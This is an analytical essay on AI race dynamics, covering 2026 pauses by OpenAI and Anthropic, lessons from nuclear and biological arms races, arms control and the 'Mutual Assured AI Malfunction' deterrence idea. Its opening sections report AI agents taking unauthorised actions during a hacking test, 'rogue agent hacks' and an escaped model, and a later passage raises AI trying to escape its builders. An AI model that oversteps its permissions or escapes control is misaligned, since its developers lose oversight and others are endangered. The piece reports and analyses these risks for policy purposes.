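Both companies have also slowed down. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also paused because an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the framework's "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring alone took about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it covered.

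Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. In one, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a hacking test by Britain's AI Security Institute. Mills and Sabin (2026) point out in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that the company had previously said it wouldn't need to pause if it followed its safety guardrails.

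Immediate harm best explains these summer pauses, since each came within weeks of an embarrassing failure. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI insisted that its measures were more than a reaction to the breach, and the evidence about Astra partly supports this. The pauses probably overlapped, so neither company gave the other much of an advantage. Because each company had its own incident to deal with, the pauses don't show that players copy each other's Safe moves.

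OpenAI's caution had limits. It began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra on 28 August, ten days after announcing that its largest reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and by 9 September Astra was the most capable model it had released to the public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). OpenAI had concluded on 7 August that Astra might be critically dangerous, and it released the model no more than about a month later.

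Anthropic announced another delay on 30 November. Amodei said the company had put off its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, and that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to safety and related projects.

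Six weeks is a substantial delay if, as Amodei says, American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But it is much shorter than Anthropic's first delay. Amodei said at CFR, an American foreign-policy think tank, that the company held back the first version of Claude for about six months because it was unsure how safe the model was.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up in the November delay. One commenter on StanislavKrym's (2026) forum post, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether Anthropic might have just finished a round of pretraining and planned to use its chips for later stages anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would probably produce a whistleblower. The outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic could settle the question if the company let them publish how it used its chips.

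Legal and financial risk may have encouraged caution too. Both companies were preparing to go public during the summer, and American law would require them to tell investors about serious risks. Another escaped model could have spoiled an offering or led the government to intervene, as it had in June when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. But OpenAI's statement about its pause doesn't mention liability, so this remains a guess.

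Competition can also reward a company for being careful. Amodei writes that he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them, and that those companies almost always took more interest in the practice afterwards. A more sceptical analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes Anthropic's emphasis on safety as a way to strengthen its market position. Both accounts may be right, since a company can profit from a safety measure that works.

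### Rivals, investors and belief

Pressure from rivals is hard to separate from pressure from customers and investors, because much of it is the same. It is more useful to ask what a company would do if its rivals stopped.

The companies mostly cite rivals to explain their own behavior. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that developers keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Coxon, who had worked at both leading companies, described his Anthropic colleagues as "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted nobody else to be as careful. He thought OpenAI's staff, by contrast, had not fully absorbed what was at stake. If he is right, some of OpenAI's haste comes from worrying too little and would continue without a rival.

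Blaming competitors is also convenient, because a company that says it would slow down if others did gets credit for good intentions without slowing down. Anthropic dropped its promise before any rival had forced it to, which is consistent with real fear but also with a wish for more freedom.

Investors seem to have less influence on short delays than one might expect. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day Amodei announced the postponement, eleven days after the company's stock market debut, Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Other news may have moved the price, and the delay did not affect the models that earn money. A pause long enough to let a competitor take customers would be a harder test of investors' tolerance.

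Developers would keep going even without rivals because they believe in the technology. Amodei expects AI to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. Someone who thinks this way has a strong reason to hurry. Executives at both companies also hope that more powerful models will work out how to make their successors safe. Anyone who relies on that hope will see some further progress in capabilities as part of safety work.

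Some of the speed of AI development now comes from AI itself. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. At that pace, a six-week delay loses as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have the year before. A company can therefore move much faster than before without having decided to take more risks.

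No study has measured how much each of these causes matters. Pressure from rivals probably explains most of the companies' refusal to promise a long pause on their own, since their policies mention competitors most directly on this point. It explains less of the pace of development, which also reflects money, conviction and better tools. The short pauses show that companies can slow down for weeks when they are frightened enough, so rivals are a poor excuse for skipping precautions that take only weeks.

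Theft plays a small part in these accounts of haste. In its policy, Anthropic worries about careless competitors, not thieves. Fear of theft actually slowed the company down, since better protection for the model weights was one of the two main reasons for the November delay. A developer that is behind might not slow down, because it has less worth stealing and more to gain from hurrying.

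## What past arms races show

As far as the public knows, no stolen frontier model has set off a race between countries. People on every side of the debate therefore use evidence from earlier arms races, especially the nuclear one. Archives and memoirs now show what each government believed about its rivals and how wrong it was. A handful of famous cases can't show how often weak security leads to a race, but they can test individual steps in the argument.

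### The race against a German bomb

The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, began as a race against Germany. In *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, Wellerstein (2015) dates the peak of American fears to mid-1942, just when the United States moved from research to production. That June the physicist Arthur Compton warned that Germany might drop atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones would be ready. Compton had no access to intelligence about the German project and assumed that German scientists knew as much as he did and might have started earlier. His warning also served his aim of speeding up the American work.

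Compton was right about what the Germans knew, but they didn't act on it as he expected. At about the same time, Germany decided that a bomb would take an immense effort and that nobody else was likely to succeed either. In *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, mentions an estimate that the German project had about 1,000 people in total. The Manhattan Project had more than 100,000 at its height.

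British intelligence concluded by the end of 1943 that German work on atomic weapons was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied that he couldn't accept this as final while any evidence pointed the other way. In November 1944 an Allied scientific mission searched captured files in Strasbourg. According to the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*, the mission's leader, Samuel Goudsmit, later wrote that the files contained "irrefutable documentary evidence" that Germany had no atomic weapons. Groves seems to have kept some doubts until the Allies had seized the German materials and scientists in the spring of 1945.

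The news did not slow the project. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist Wellerstein names as having left the Los Alamos weapons laboratory once the German threat had faded. The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan in August.

The Americans hurried to build the bomb without any theft or German crash programme, which is strong evidence that suspicion alone can speed up a race. Their fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1942, when the two countries were in similar positions. But by the time American leaders learned that they were racing alone, the project had factories, staff and another use for the bomb. A company with investors and customers might carry on for similar reasons if it found out that its rivals were far behind.

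### What Soviet spies contributed

In 1941, Soviet spies obtained a British report on the feasibility of an atomic bomb, but the Soviet government at first did nothing with it. The German army was approaching Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who controlled the secret police, suspected a trap. The most valuable material came later from Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos. Fuchs described the plutonium bomb in detail and reported a problem with plutonium that Soviet physicists could not have found themselves, because they had no samples. The Soviets copied the American design for their first bomb, which they tested in August 1949.

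Estimates of how much time atomic spying saved the Soviet Union are fairly close. In 1950 Gordon Dean, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, estimated one to two years, according to Papers Past's *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a more recent estimate of six months to two years. According to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), Holloway thinks stolen secrets saved months or even years.

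Nobody can measure how much espionage helped the Soviet nuclear project, because nobody knows how the project would have gone without it. In the 1990s, former intelligence officers claimed most of the credit, and two veterans of the project, Khariton and Smirnov, rejected that claim in *The Khariton version*. But even the scientists admitted that the stolen information had kept them from pursuing approaches that wouldn't have worked.

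The Soviet Union still needed four years to build a bomb after it had the design, mainly because it lacked materials and factories. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, had originally promised a bomb by 1947. In August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where its uranium would come from. Soviet officers had found 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany that spring, and Kurchatov estimated that this saved a year on the first experimental reactor. By 1951 the project employed more than 600,000 people, about half of them mining uranium or looking for it.

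Stolen secrets could also mislead. Fuchs passed on early American ideas for a hydrogen bomb, but they turned out not to work. Soviet scientists kept trying to make one of these designs work until early 1954, according to Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*. Their first hydrogen bomb, tested in 1953, used an original Soviet idea.

The bombing of Hiroshima, not espionage, started the Soviet race for the atomic bomb. Stalin's spies had told him about the American project for years, yet in May 1945 his officials were asking for only about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. He ordered a crash programme two weeks after the bombing, a visible American success that no amount of security at Los Alamos could have hidden.

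The Soviet test then alarmed the Americans. According to Houghton, it came almost four years earlier than their national security experts had expected. On 31 January 1950 President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue. Fuchs had signed his confession only four days earlier, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) reports, and Holloway judges that this was too late to affect the decision. But supporters of the new bomb used the confession to argue for more urgency, so the discovery of a theft added some pressure to a race already under way.

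Truman's announcement had a clearer effect in Moscow. Soviet physicists had recommended a hydrogen bomb in the summer of 1949, and Beria had done nothing about it. After newspapers reported the American decision, he asked for draft orders, and Stalin signed them before the end of February.

Haste also made the work less safe. Holloway (2004), in *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, reviews an account of the Soviet project that describes how the push for quick results harmed the environment and led managers to neglect workers' health. This supports the link between racing and carelessness, although the victims were mostly Soviet citizens.

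A government that leads an arms race may use the time to build more weapons. Aschenbrenner wants the leader in AI to spend its lead on safety. The American lead in nuclear weapons lasted four years, longer than he hopes for in AI. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy, but Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that Washington and Moscow had no substantive discussions about the bomb between Hiroshima and the opening of UN negotiations in June 1946. Those negotiations failed, and by 1953 the United States had about 1,000 fission bombs.

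### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Two months later it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Many Americans came to believe that the Soviet Union would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a volume of CIA documents and essays, reprints the journalist Fred Kaplan's account of how the American estimates changed. The later figures come from the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), a declassified intelligence estimate. RussianSpaceWeb gives the number of launch pads planned for the first Soviet ICBM, the R-7.

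| Source of the figure | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|
| Joint estimate, November 1957 | 500 by the end of 1962, or a year earlier in a crash programme |
| Joint estimate, February 1960 | 140 to 200 on launchers by mid-1961 |
| Army and Navy dissent, February 1960 | 50 by mid-1961 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | About 50 launchers |
| R-7 pads at the two launch sites | 6 |

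According to Kaplan, no solid evidence supported the figure of 500. Air Force intelligence had earlier predicted 500 Soviet bombers, and when the bombers failed to appear, it kept the number and applied it to missiles. A high estimate of Soviet forces justified a large American force, and so a bigger budget for the Air Force. The Army and Navy, which competed for the same money, produced much lower estimates that were closer to the truth but also suited their own interests.

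Soviet secrecy and boasting made the error worse. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, announced in 1959 that his country was mass-producing ICBMs. American analysts who found no missiles could not tell whether there were none or they had looked in the wrong places. Some strategists at RAND tested their conclusions by assuming that the Soviet Union had only 150 or 250 missiles, figures they considered cautious. They did not know that parts of the American government expected only 50.

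Satellite photographs settled the matter. In August 1960 the first successful mission of the Corona programme brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 flights by U-2 spy planes. By September 1961 American analysts thought they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. A Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovsky, also told Western intelligence that Khrushchev was bluffing. Bird and Bird conclude that the gap had been in America's favour.

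The correction helped the Kennedy administration plan its weapons purchases more sensibly and weakened Khrushchev's position in the Berlin crisis, but it did not end the build-up. By September 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman ICBM launchers and 656 launchers on submarines, the defence secretary said in his "Mutual Deterrence" speech (McNamara, 1967). McNamara argued that security depended on preparing for "a worst plausible case", but he also warned that a heavy American missile defence would push the Soviet Union into building more missiles. He called this process the "nuclear action-reaction phenomenon" (University of Toronto's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*).

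The Soviet Union did build more. Holloway says its leaders decided after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 to match American numbers, mostly because they wanted the United States to treat them as equals. By the mid-1980s the world had about 70,000 nuclear weapons. Better information can remove a false reason for racing, but not pride, budgets or real reasons for fear. In its *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968), the CIA accepted that its estimates had contributed to the crisis but denied that they had caused it.

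### A secret programme and a smuggling network

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but included no inspections. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States had already given up its biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its own programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. Tens of thousands of people worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other agents.

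In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the real cause but couldn't prove it. Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

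This is the clearest case of covert scaling, and it did not cause a race. The United States never restarted its own programme, partly because it did not know what the Soviet Union was doing and partly because it saw little military use for biological weapons. There was suspicion on the Soviet side, however. Ken Alibek, another senior scientist who later defected, believed that the Americans had a secret programme too until he visited American sites in 1991. Inspections might have changed his mind much earlier.

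Stolen centrifuge designs helped Pakistan build nuclear weapons, but its rivalry with India came before the theft. Pakistan began its weapons programme in 1972, after losing a war with India. In the early 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch company that helped develop centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. A colleague, Frits Veerman, reported his suspicions about Khan, but Khan left for Pakistan in 1975 with designs and the names of suppliers. Pakistan used the designs to enrich uranium for its bombs, which it tested in 1998.

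From the late 1980s Khan and a group of middlemen sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Libya also received a warhead design. The buyers' progress depended on their own industry and expertise. Iran acquired its first designs and parts in 1987 and announced its first successful enrichment at Natanz in 2006. Libya bought a lot of equipment but never got a plant working. In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which gave up its programme two months later. Khan confessed on television in February 2004.

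Technology stolen from one careless company spread to Pakistan and three other countries over nearly thirty years. Making and shipping the machines was slow, which gave other governments time to react.

### Agreements that lasted for a while

Rivals have also agreed to slow down. In the Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their fleets of battleships and stopped almost all construction of new ones for ten years. The Americans and British could each keep 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The treaty had no inspectors, but it worked fairly well because battleships took years to build, in shipyards that foreign observers could watch.

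Spying helped the countries reach this agreement. American code-breakers read the Japanese delegation's telegrams and learned that Tokyo would accept a smaller share than it was demanding. But the treaty limited the size of each cruiser and not the number of cruisers, so the countries began competing in these smaller ships, and Japan made some of them heavier than the rules allowed. Japan wanted equality with the United States and Britain, so in 1934 it gave notice that it would leave, and the limits ended in 1936.

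The United States and the Soviet Union reached their first agreement on long-range missiles in 1972. It froze the number of launchers, which each side could count with its own satellites, and both promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. But satellites couldn't show how many warheads a missile carried, and the agreement didn't limit the number of warheads. Both countries put several warheads on their missiles, so their arsenals grew while they complied with the agreement.

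In a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors visited bases and watched the two sides destroy nearly 2,700 missiles. A complete ban was easier to check than a limit, because finding even one banned missile would prove a violation. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty specified. The United States later accused Russia of building a forbidden missile, which Russia denied, and left the treaty in 2019.

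The 2010 New START treaty allowed the United States and Russia up to 18 inspections each per year. The inspections stopped during the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. The United States had withdrawn from a separate treaty limiting missile defences in 2002 because it wanted to build them.

Past arms control agreements worked when each side could count the weapons that mattered, and several ended when a government no longer wanted the limits. Better inspections would not have persuaded Japan to accept a smaller navy forever. Even so, a treaty that lasts ten or fifteen years could be very valuable if AI safety researchers need only that much time.

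### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), contributors Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. The same AI often has both military and civilian uses, so inspectors would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets. Nuclear technology is different because it needs visible facilities and has a narrow range of uses.

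Forbidden AI development, like biological weapons work, is easier to hide than a battleship. The Soviet agency Biopreparat could hide weapons work because making medicines and growing anthrax require much of the same equipment. Similarly, a developer can hide a forbidden training run in a data centre that uses the same equipment for permitted work.

Supporters of AI treaties often argue that chips could play the role of fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium in a bomb. The comparison is useful for finding new supplies but is a poor guide to setting lasting limits.

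| | Fissile material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Production | A few large, unusual plants | A few large, unusual factories |
| Civilian use | Most power reactors need only weakly enriched uranium | Businesses use the same chips as the military |
| Amount needed | Kilograms for each bomb, because of physics | Thousands of chips or more, but fewer as methods improve |
| Useful life | Decades or longer | A few years at the frontier |
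| Evidence of misuse | Radiation and missing material | Often nothing visible from outside |

British physicists calculated in 1941 that a bomb would need about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium. A bomb still needs kilograms of fissile material, so a limit on uranium can stay effective for generations. A limit on chips, by contrast, weakens each year as algorithms improve. But chips wear out and become obsolete, so a country that loses its supply can't rely on its old stock for long, as it could with a stock of plutonium.

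An even bigger difference is that model weights can be copied. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a description of a bomb, but the Soviets still had to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium. A thief with stolen weights and enough chips can run the model without any comparable work. The estimates of how much time Fuchs saved the Soviets are therefore a poor guide to how much time stolen weights would save. They are a better guide to the theft of algorithmic insights, because a thief who steals those still has to train a model and may copy the victim's mistakes along with its discoveries.

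A country that had stolen weights but no chips to run them would be closer to Libya, which had nuclear weapon designs it could not use. A. Q. Khan, Libya's supplier, had to send heavy machinery by sea, and one intercepted ship helped expose his whole network. But someone selling stolen weights could send the same file to ten buyers without manufacturing anything. Governments would have much less time to stop the spread, and would have to monitor the buyers' chips.

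Governments paid for and controlled nuclear weapons, whereas companies build frontier AI. AI is harder to stop because it has civilian value, and a government that cancels a bomb has no customers to lose. But private ownership also gives governments some advantages. They can regulate a company, and its rivals know more about its released models than the Americans knew about Soviet missiles in 1958, though this isn't true of its unreleased models.

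The habit of exaggerating a rival's strength probably carries over to AI, because AI companies want chips, contracts and lighter rules, much as the Air Force wanted bombers. This does not make their warnings about competitors false, just as it did not make Compton's dishonest. But governments should get an estimate of a rival's strength from someone who does not benefit from a high one, and should tell those who rely on it about any serious disagreement.

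Perhaps the most important difference is that AI may harm whoever builds it, for example by trying to escape, which a bomb in storage cannot do. In 1942 some Manhattan Project physicists worried that an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, but they could calculate from known physics that it would not. Nobody can make an equally reliable calculation about a model more capable than its developers.

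A common argument for spreading nuclear weapons is weaker when applied to AI that could endanger its own builder. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets*, some who spied for Moscow thought the world would be safer if no nation had a monopoly on the bomb. They may have had a point about weapons that governments could control and were afraid to use. But if developers can't control a dangerous AI, a second copy adds another chance of disaster without protecting anyone from the first. Equality between rivals might still discourage a deliberate attack, but it would not prevent an accident.

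A shared danger could also make cooperation easier than it was with nuclear weapons. In 1961 Khrushchev and President Kennedy told each other that they both knew what a nuclear war would mean. Holloway thinks this helped restrain them in the Cuban crisis a year later. They had seen Hiroshima and many tests, but AI developers disagree about how dangerous their work is, and there may be no small disaster that convinces them in time. Sverdlovsk is a discouraging example, since the Soviet government hid a deadly accident there and continued the programme.

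The volume by Kreps and colleagues also includes opposing views on the speed of the race. Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is the uncertain one before AGI arrives, when states may misjudge one another, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, replies that speed itself leads companies and countries to cut corners.

The missile gap supports Kreps's view that uncertainty is dangerous, but not the proposed remedy. The Americans learned how many missiles the Soviet Union had from cameras and an informant, not by building their own missiles faster. The Soviet bomb project supports Brundage's worry that haste makes work less safe. The case for openness does not depend on the case for speed, since a country could try to learn more about its rivals while slowing its own work.

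## Rivalry and agreement between states

A country that slows down and tries to learn more about its rivals still has to worry about how its own precautions look to them. In what political scientists call the security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety look threatening to another, which responds in kind, leaving both less safe. John Herz, who named the dilemma in 1950, saw that it can happen even if neither state wants to dominate the other. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) starts from a similar premise, that no higher authority protects states from one another, so each guards its relative power, which AI could shift quickly.

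Two states can end up racing even if both would prefer not to. Suppose each can either race or pace itself. A state scores 4 points if both pace, 3 if it races while the other paces, 2 if both race and 0 if it paces alone. Both would rather pace together than win. But if a state thinks the other will pace with probability p, its expected score is 4p if it paces and 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2, if it races. Pacing is the better choice only if p is above two-thirds, so both states will race if each is only 60 percent confident that the other will pace.

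Suppose a state that paces alone finds out that the other is racing early enough to limit its loss, so it scores 1 instead of 0. It will then pace if p, its confidence that the other state will pace, is above one-half, so two states with 60 percent confidence would both pace. The scores are invented, but they show why a government might care as much about early warning as about the other side's good intentions.

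### How precautions look from the other side

American officials defend export controls on AI chips as protection against a rival that copies American models. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, alleged in a White House memo that Chinese organisations were stealing American companies' most advanced AI through "industrial-scale" operations. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department then tightened the controls on 16 November, further restricting China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres.

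China can respond to export curbs by making its own chips. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that Chinese state media and commentators broadly agreed that more curbs would only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. China may buy Nvidia's second-tier H200 chip under licence, but Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, says it has ordered few of them while it tries to build its own supply. He thinks China is probably many years behind.

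Chips made in China help protect the country against an American embargo, but they also weaken Washington's best means of slowing China down and would make Chinese computing power harder to track. Each government can therefore justify its next move by pointing to the other's latest one.

Closer ties between governments and laboratories can also lead rival states to misread defensive security. American companies hire former intelligence officers to keep spies out, and the National Security Agency helps decide which models need special handling. These are sensible defensive steps, but to a Chinese analyst, a laboratory with cleared staff, guarded buildings and no outside network connections could easily look like a weapons programme.

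The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has suggested a Manhattan Project for AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think such a project would probably lead to extreme escalation. China could watch the site by satellite. It would have reason to fear both American success and an American accident, and might act before either happened.

### Why each side distrusts a slowdown

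In September 2026 several leaders of American AI companies called for slower development. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. That week Bessent rejected a pause "because the Chinese won't pause," according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He added that "nothing else matters" if China pulled ahead.

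House Speaker Mike Johnson also argued that a moratorium would make the United States lose its advantage over China, and he thought AI companies could regulate themselves. Neither remark, as reported, mentions an offer that China had rejected.

If officials believe nothing matters more than staying ahead, they may accept a very high risk of disaster. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that governments could tolerate a more than 10 percent chance of losing control of AI. By contrast, when Manhattan Project scientists worried about igniting the atmosphere, Arthur Compton put the highest acceptable risk at three in a million.

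Some Chinese commentators see the slowdown proposals as another way to hold China back. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times, collects their views. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, said of the American companies: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, called the safety argument "a packaged narrative for capital to protect its own interests". Zhou Mi, a researcher at a trade academy, thinks Americans expect other countries to treat them the way Americans would treat others. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, responded to the slowdown debate by warning against fear-mongering and confrontation.

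The suspicion of containment has some basis. In his letter asking for a slowdown, Amodei also urged Washington to tighten chip controls and act against distillation by Chinese laboratories. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the plan was for China to slow down more. But this doesn't show that the safety worries are a pretence. Ma also predicted that no company would slow down, but OpenAI had already paused some of its training in August, and Anthropic later delayed its next model.

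The newspaper chose commentators who agreed with one another, so they may not represent the range of Chinese opinion. Researchers at Fudan University wrote in May that the long-term prospects for cooperation with the United States on AI "remain promising".

American opinion varies too. Two weeks before Xi Jinping visited Washington, Conner, Murphy and Fritz argued in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) that the two governments should consider a joint slowdown. They suggested that the governments agree on how to define urgent safety concerns and share some AI research.

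### Whether race talk creates the race

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh warned that talking about AI as a race could be dangerous even if nobody was racing yet. Such talk makes it harder for countries to discuss risks openly and work together, and it could start a real race, in which developers neglect safety and governments come closer to conflict. They wanted leaders to present AI as a shared project for the common good.

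By 2025, many Americans were describing a race with China to superintelligence. ÓhÉigeartaigh returned to the subject that year in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, arguing that there was little evidence that China was making an all-out effort to get there first.

In the game above, if officials' speeches reduce each side's confidence in the other from 70 to 60 percent, both switch from pacing to racing, even though neither has changed what it wants. Bessent's statement that the Chinese won't pause and Ma's statement that the Americans won't could both come true this way.

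But talk can't be the only cause. In 2017, before Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh published their warning, the Chinese government announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. Chinese companies also have ordinary commercial reasons to compete. Actions may matter more than speeches. Stalin ordered his crash programme after the United States had used an atomic bomb, and Beijing probably learns more about American intentions from chip controls than from any interview. Officials could still avoid making the problem worse by saying what they know about Chinese plans and what they only assume.

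Sarah Kreps would rather get through the race quickly, because she thinks the uncertain period before AGI is the most dangerous. Suppose each month brings a 2 percent chance that one state misjudges the other and attacks. Over 24 months, the chance of an attack would be about 38 percent. If faster development shortened the period to 12 months, the chance would fall to about 22 percent.

However, governments would also have less time to work out what their rivals were doing. If this doubled the monthly risk to 4 percent, the chance of an attack over 12 months would be about 39 percent, and the extra speed would not have made an attack less likely. Kreps's argument also depends on what states expect to happen once AGI arrives. If a state expects its rival's AGI to leave it defenceless, the approach of AGI could itself provoke an attack.

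### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks (head of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (founder of the data company Scale AI) think the threat of such an attack could keep the peace. They describe a situation in which a state that tries to dominate the world through AI has to expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In their view, the great powers are already in this situation, whether or not they have recognised it.

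A rival could choose from increasingly serious threats.

| Step | What a rival might do |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Read a developer's internal messages or break into employees' phones |
| Covert sabotage | Steal weights, spoil a training run or make chips fail more often |
| Open cyberattack | Attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, or delete code |
| Physical attack | Strike a data centre or its power plant |
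| Wider conflict | Strike many data centres or threaten things unrelated to AI |

The threat of intervention might work because a rival has a reason to intervene whether or not the developer keeps control of its AI. Losing control would endanger everyone, while keeping it may give the developer overwhelming power over other states. This logic applies even if Russia, China and the United States don't trust one another or sign a treaty, as long as each understands that the others would act.

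Defending a project would also be difficult. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building data centres deep underground would take three to five times as long as usual and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. The operator would struggle to cool the chips or add more of them, and spies could sabotage the site during construction.

Even so, states would have to maintain the arrangement. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side to make clear which actions would provoke which response, and to build large data centres far from cities. They also suggest that states agree not to fortify data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972. Each side would have to leave alone data centres that only serve customers.

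MAIM is hard to reconcile with better laboratory security, because it requires states to be able to spy on and damage one another's projects. Hendrycks and colleagues want stronger protection against terrorists and other rogue actors, but they also point out that one unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. SL5 security would close most such openings, but a government that protected its laboratories this well could appear to be preparing to dominate everyone else. Leaving laboratories open only to other great powers isn't practical, because criminals may find the same flaws.

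Stealing weights is also an unusual form of sabotage, since the victim still has its model. Theft can prevent a monopoly by adding another developer, but that developer could also lose control of the AI.

#### The problem of seeing enough

A state can't deter a project it doesn't know about. Satellites can find a large data centre but can't show what its chips are doing, and an important new training method may leave no visible trace. A government could therefore miss a real bid for dominance or attack a harmless project.

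Suppose that 5 percent of a rival's large projects are real bids for dominance, and that intelligence agencies flag 90 percent of those and 10 percent of the others. Out of 1,000 projects, they would flag 45 real bids and 95 harmless projects, so about two-thirds of their alarms would be false. These numbers are illustrative, but false alarms are a serious problem whenever the threat a government fears is rare.

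Rapid AI progress would make it harder for states to keep track of each other's projects. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher making progress ten times as fast as today. If an intelligence agency took three months to confirm what was happening, the project would have made what is now two and a half years of progress in that time.

Their paper offers two replies to this objection. They expect spies to learn a lot, because AI companies are easy to break into and employees' phones and messages reveal their work. They also argue that the threat of sabotage would give states a reason to accept inspections, since a developer that can prove its project is harmless is less likely to be attacked. In future, AI inspectors could examine a rival's code on site and, to protect its secrets, report only whether the rival was following the rules. In the example above, inspections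 that cut the false alarm rate from 10 to 1 percent would make about 83 percent of alarms correct.

The first reply weakens as companies improve their security. The second is more promising, but it means that MAIM needs an inspection agreement after all, and the equipment for the most reliable inspections isn't ready. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that AI inspectors are still speculative. They don't expect the standoff to last for decades, and hope states will use the time to develop ways of checking on one another.

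Another weakness of secret sabotage as a deterrent is that its target may not notice it, since training runs sometimes fail on their own. A developer that blames sabotage on a software bug won't be deterred from trying again. A developer may also blame a foreign enemy for a real bug and retaliate.

### Three routes to a deal

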